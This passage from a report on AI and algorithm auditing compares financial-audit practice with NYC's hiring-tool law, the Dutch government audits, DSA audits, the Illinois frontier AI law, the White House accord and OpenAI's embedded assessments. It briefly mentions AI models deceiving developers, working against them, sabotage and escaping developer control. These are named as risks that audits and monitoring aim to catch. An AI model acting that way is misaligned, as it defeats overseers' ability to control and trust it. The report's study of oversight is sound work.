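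Evidence also comes from inside the profession, where Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed the field and interviewed ten experts. According to Wright's (2022) summary of their study, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the field largely agrees on what should happen, but it is doubtful whether people do it. Lam and colleagues cite the same study as finding that in most audits, auditors publish neither their results nor their methods, often because clients insist on confidentiality. Ten interviews cannot show how common each problem is, and auditors stand to gain from rules that require audits. Still, their agreement suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of binding requirements rather than of ideas about what to do.

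Abeba Birhane and colleagues asked in 2024 which audits lead to accountability. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* reports that few do. One reason is that auditors focus on a model's outputs and do not learn how the organisation around it works. An auditor may show that the hiring tool rejects too many capable women without finding out who set the threshold or who has the power to change it.

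Auditors could also examine the organisation, as accountants do when they test internal controls. That would help them explain a fault, but it would not force anyone to correct it. An adverse opinion on a company's accounts can frighten lenders and investors into acting. A developer whose hiring tool fails a voluntary audit can keep the report private unless a law, a contract or a customer requires disclosure. *Outsider Oversight* compares this situation with audits of companies' environmental and social records, where conflicts of interest have also undermined quality.

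### From one model to the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* revises the financial audit approach for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. It argues that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company. A company may submit its best-behaved model while using a riskier one internally. It may change a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a company may protect its public product well but store the model's files so poorly that a thief could copy the whole model.

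The auditor should examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. This is closer to financial audit than most earlier proposals, since an accountant would not give an opinion on a company after inspecting only its most profitable branch. If a vendor builds a hiring tool on another company's language model, the paper argues, an audit of the vendor is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

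The paper replaces the accountants' two levels of assurance with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Typical work | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
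| AAL-2, moderate | Months of tests, document checks and interviews | Sloppy practices; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring with full access | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or deception that disables the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
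| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even with fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. When the paper appeared in January 2026, only the first level, AAL-1, was available. The paper counted the non-profit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-3 seemed possible in early 2027 at best, and AAL-4 in late 2027.

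The AAL scale resembles accounting's levels of assurance less than the labels suggest. Accountants can apply either of their two levels to the same subject, but higher AALs widen the subject from one system to the whole company, so a reader cannot treat them as different degrees of confidence in the same claim. The paper acknowledges that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit.

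AAL-4, the top level of the scale, goes beyond what financial auditors offer. It takes its idea of very high assurance from the verification of arms control treaties, where each side assumes that the other may cheat. It sets this standard because future AI systems may be dangerous enough to make the uncertainty of an ordinary audit unacceptable. For a hiring tool, hardware inspections and surprise visits would cost far more than the remaining risk could justify.

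### A prototype tested on two systems

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by Rachel Kim, Blaine Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, presents a more modest procedure for ordinary AI systems. The procedure had to examine both the process and its results, include everyone from managers to the people affected, give clear instructions, recommend improvements and have evidence that it worked.

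The prototype has four parts. A table sets out who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. The assurer uses a list of interview questions to find out whether each person did their part. A "maturity matrix" describes good practice at every stage, and the assurer grades both the work and its results against it. For the hiring tool, the matrix might show careful testing before launch and no monitoring afterwards, which gives the developer more information than a single failing grade. The last part is a template for the report, partly based on accounting practice.

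The researchers tried the procedure on a tool that tags business documents in a large private company and another that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They found early evidence that the method was sound, worked in different organisations and could identify problems specific to each system. The tests also showed that assurers need flexibility and that the timing of the work matters.

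This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the people who designed the procedure also ran both trials, and the experts judged how useful it looked without applying it themselves. A better test would compare the grades that two independent teams give the same system.

The researchers also assume, without trying to prove it, that a better development process leads to a better system. Accountants make a similar assumption when they rely on internal controls, but they can check it by testing individual payments against invoices. The researchers say that establishing the link for AI systems would take long studies across several fields.

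## What happened when such audits were carried out and required by law?

Public authorities have tried algorithm audits on a larger scale than the two trials at Carnegie Mellon. In the Netherlands, the state's own auditor examined government algorithms. New York City left audits of hiring tools to private firms, and the European Union did the same for audits of the largest online platforms. Illinois will require yearly audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

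### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit checks how the central government spends public money and carries out its policies. It has more independence and access than most algorithm auditors, because it has a legal right to the information it needs and a ministry that dislikes its findings cannot replace it with another auditor.

In 2021 the Court published an audit framework for algorithms, based on existing laws and standards. Its criteria fell into four groups, with ethical questions spread among them. Governance and accountability covered who is responsible for an algorithm and what it is meant to achieve. Model and data covered data quality and checks for bias. The third group covered privacy. The fourth, IT general controls, is a routine part of financial audits and includes passwords, backups and permission to change the software. For the hiring tool, an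 auditor might check whether a programmer who left the developer last year can still log in and alter the scores.

The Court applied the framework to nine algorithms and published the results in May 2022 as *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*. It chose both simple and complex algorithms that affect citizens or businesses. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over the algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

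The police used a system to predict where and when crime was likely, but did not check it for bias. The national office for identity data used an algorithm to assess the quality of passport photographs, but could not verify the results itself. That office and the justice ministry's migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without settling who was responsible for what.

These are mostly failures of control. The Court could fault the police for never checking for bias without proving that their predictions were biased. This approach has the same logic as ICAEW's advice to concentrate on controls, and it let the Court apply one set of criteria to very different algorithms. But a pass is weaker evidence about an algorithm's results than about its controls, because an agency could test carefully, find a gap between two groups, decide that the gap was acceptable and still have good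 controls.

The result of three passes out of nine is also weak evidence about Dutch government algorithms in general, because the Court did not choose the nine at random. Even if it had, the result would have been consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%. In 2024 the Court asked 70 government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems that they were using or trying out. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and had entered only about 5% in the public algorithm register.

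### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, comes closest to requiring an audit of this report's running example. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

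The auditor calculates an impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median instead of the selection rate.

A ratio based on the median can miss a large gap among the highest-scoring candidates. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and 104 of the men (52%) and 46 of the women (46%) score above the median. The women's ratio is 0.88. If the employer then interviews only the 30 highest scorers, 26 men and 4 women, the interview rates are 13% and 4% and their ratio is 0.31, but the employer would still publish 0.88.

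The law does better on combinations of groups. The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two together. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool passes 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. Men and women both have a 50% pass rate, and so do white and Black applicants, so the separate ratios are all 1.0. But white women and Black men each have a combined ratio of 0.67. An auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the law does not require any test for age or disability.

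An auditor is independent if they had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, no job with the employer or the vendor, and no financial interest in either. The city does not require auditors to have a licence or training. An employer who breaks the law can face a penalty of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.31 has still complied with it.

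### Why a missing report means nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The study cannot show that any of the 373 employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside a résumé and a reference, and give it no more weight than either, can decide that the law does not apply and does not have to tell anyone about that decision.

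An employer that published no report may not use such a tool, may use one that falls outside the definition, may have interpreted the definition in its own favor, or may be ignoring the law, and its website doesn't show which. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance". If only the 18 employers that published reports used covered tools, compliance was 100%. If 100 employers did, it was 18%, and if all 391 did, it was 4.6%.

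The same discretion also distorts the published record. Nearly all the impact ratios the students found were above 0.80. The tools may be fair, or employers with poor results may find reasons not to publish. Suppose 70 employers have ratios above 0.80 and 30 have ratios below it. If 20 of the first group and one of the second publish, about 95% of the published reports will show ratios above 0.80, though only 70% of the employers have them.

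*Auditing Work*, by Lara Groves and colleagues (2024), draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concludes that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law defined key terms so loosely that auditors, vendors and employers worked out for themselves what it meant in practice. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool. Auditors also struggled to get data, and they disagreed so widely about what an auditor should do that the paper distinguishes four roles. These findings help explain why the law produced so few public reports.

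The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department waited for complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Candidates are also unlikely to complain about a tool if the employer never tells them it used one.

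The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. These are unproven, for the reason Wright and colleagues give, but the department, unlike the students, can ask an employer which tools it uses and how. A rule requiring every employer to declare either an audit or its reason for not needing one would let outsiders ask the same question.

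### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) follows the model of financial audit more closely than any other law on algorithms. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The law covers LinkedIn, where many employers look for candidates, but not ordinary hiring tools.

The European Commission set the detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/436, and an accountant would recognise most of them:

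| Element | Rule for DSA audits |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The Act's obligations, plus any codes of conduct the platform has joined |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable |
| Audit risk | Takes account of inherent, control and detection risk |
| Materiality | The threshold beyond which errors, alone or together, would reasonably affect the findings |
| Independence | No related non-audit services for a year before and a year after; no more than ten years in a row; no fee that depends on the result |
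| Opinion | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation, and any negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the obligations negative. This means the auditor never has to add up privacy failures and bias failures, which have no common unit. The drawback is that a faulty contact form can count as much as a failure to protect children. A platform with 80 obligations and an independent 99% chance of passing each one would have only a 45% chance of a positive overall opinion.

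The platforms published the first reports in late 2024. The large accounting firms carried out most of the audits, several of them under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*. FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, which Koshiyama and Kazim co-founded, audited Wikipedia, so the UCL group's idea had led to at least one legally required audit.

Many of the first reports gave a negative overall opinion even though the auditors found that the platforms complied with most individual obligations. The second round, a year later, again included negative opinions. A reader therefore learns little from the overall opinion and has to read the conclusion on each obligation. In several cases the auditor gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the most important ones.

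A platform that receives a negative opinion has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. The opinion does not itself bring a fine. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any auditor had reported.

### What researchers criticised in the DSA audits

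Researchers had doubts before the first audits began. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that auditors might come to serve the few very large platforms that choose and pay them. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noelle Gaumann expected the big accounting firms to dominate the market and to replace ambitious methods with standard procedures that fit tight deadlines.

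The first reports gave some support to the second prediction. The Act requires platforms to assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These criteria are much less exact than an accountant would want. Some auditors filled the gap with the platform's own definitions and benchmarks, so the company had helped set the criteria for its own audit. Auditors also organised their reports differently and gave varying amounts of detail, which made platforms hard to compare.

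The UCL group's 2024 article places DSA audits at access level 1, where the auditor sees only documents and processes. This misstates the law, because the Act obliges a platform to give its auditor access to "all relevant data and premises" and to answer questions. The delegated regulation also provides for tests, which can include experiments on algorithmic systems. An auditor who suspected that LinkedIn showed fewer well-paid jobs to women could therefore go well beyond level 1 by asking for the data or setting up test accounts.

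The article's description is closer to what many auditors did. Much of their evidence came from policies, interviews and tests of internal controls, which accounting firms usually rely on. Outsiders may eventually be able to check some of the results, because the Act separately lets approved researchers apply for platforms' internal data, under detailed rules that took effect only in October 2025.

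### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk and requires a conformity assessment before they go on sale. The developer of a hiring tool carries out this assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Outside bodies have a role mainly in some biometric systems and in products such as medical devices, which already need outside checks. The developer's assessment is not assurance in the accountants' sense, because it has no independent practitioner. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

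### Three American states

The newest American laws apply to the companies that develop frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI) rather than to employers that use AI. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act's main audit duties begin in 2028.

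According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memo from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Illinois audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Every year, an independent third party must audit their compliance with the Act and assess their internal controls.

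The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster, the auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer sends the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general and publishes a redacted copy within 30 days.

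This is a much stronger design than New York City's. It is harder for a company to argue that it falls outside a size threshold than outside a test of how far recruiters rely on a score. The state will also know which companies owe it a report, since large developers must register from January 2027, according to Levi and colleagues. But the developer writes the safety framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, so an auditor can find full compliance with a weak framework.

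The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". American accountants have a body of rules by that name, but no equivalent exists for frontier AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's September overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls effective assessment "an open technical and policy challenge" because even specialists struggle to build tests that measure what they intend. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

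A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. This is about what *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates an audit at its second level would cost. The fine alone may not persuade a large developer to be audited, but the publicity of being the only company without a report might.

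Two other states have started with the auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California passed two measures in 2026. One asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for "independent verification organizations", and the other sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the measures in Illinois and California, so its account of their promise is not neutral.

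California's register and DSIT's plan are both meant to help customers tell competent AI auditors from incompetent ones. California's ban on unregistered auditors is stricter than anything in DSIT's plan, which begins with a voluntary code. The register's value will depend on what the state requires of applicants, because if anyone could join by filling in a form, it would only make weak auditors look official.

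### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI, which later reports list under SpaceX.

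The two-page accord has four layers. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of independent board members then receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Large companies organise their financial reporting in much the same way, with controls, internal audit, external audit and an audit committee.

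At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the government set dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards should be in place, and the companies will aim to have held a first meeting of the board committee. The list includes no deadline for the auditor to finish.

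The companies will hire auditors a month before setting the standards those auditors will apply. This order is awkward, because an accountant checks that suitable standards exist before accepting an engagement. It does at least give a good auditor the chance to object to vague ones.

The auditor's job is also unclear. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Under the accord, the company does the monitoring through its own controls, and the auditor judges whether those controls work. An auditor who also did the monitoring would be judging their own work.

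| | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The six companies that signed |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | Whether safety controls work |
| Who may audit | An independent third party with expertise in frontier safety | An independent auditor or evaluator, without further definition |
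| Who receives the report | The state, and the public in redacted form | The board committee |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |
| Timing | Yearly from 2028 | Auditor hired by the end of 2026 |

The sharpest published criticism of the accord comes from Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. She points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation, all of which would favour firms like hers. But the gap she describes is real, and much the same gap let employers and auditors in New York decide for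 themselves what the law meant.

Desai also mentions a joint product from the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and a body called AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants check a service company's controls, with technical tests that assessors run on AI agents every quarter. The pairing makes sense because accountants know how to test controls, but few know how to attack a model. However, the AICPA's members would earn fees from it, and testing more often does not by itself make the tester independent.

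### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the company presents this as keeping its commitments under the accord.

The four have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice.
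- METR, a non-profit evaluator, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's task is the closest to the accord's third layer because it examines whether the company's checks work. Goodfire's task is closer to what accountants call consulting, since the client is the main reader. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, but a financial auditor that had done the same would still have trouble appearing independent.

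The main dispute is over access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

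Under these limits, auditors have much less access to staff than UK financial auditors, who expect unrestricted access. An employee who knows that colleagues skipped a safety test is also less likely to say so if the employer will know about the conversation in advance.

The rules on publication are better. As Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo will publish two reports that set out its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the auditor's right to describe its working conditions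 "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential.

That right serves part of the purpose of a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, since readers learn that evidence was missing. It is weaker because accounting standards specify which opinion an auditor must give for a given gap in the evidence, while Apollo has to decide for itself how much a refusal should count.

No audit under the Illinois law has taken place, and none is due before 2028. The accord's deadline for hiring auditors had not yet passed in early December 2026. There have been outside assessments of frontier companies, and NPR credits one recent report, on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development, with raising concern about how fast that work is moving. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes work that would last until about the end of December, and Apollo's four months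 at OpenAI would run until March 2027, counting from the announcements.
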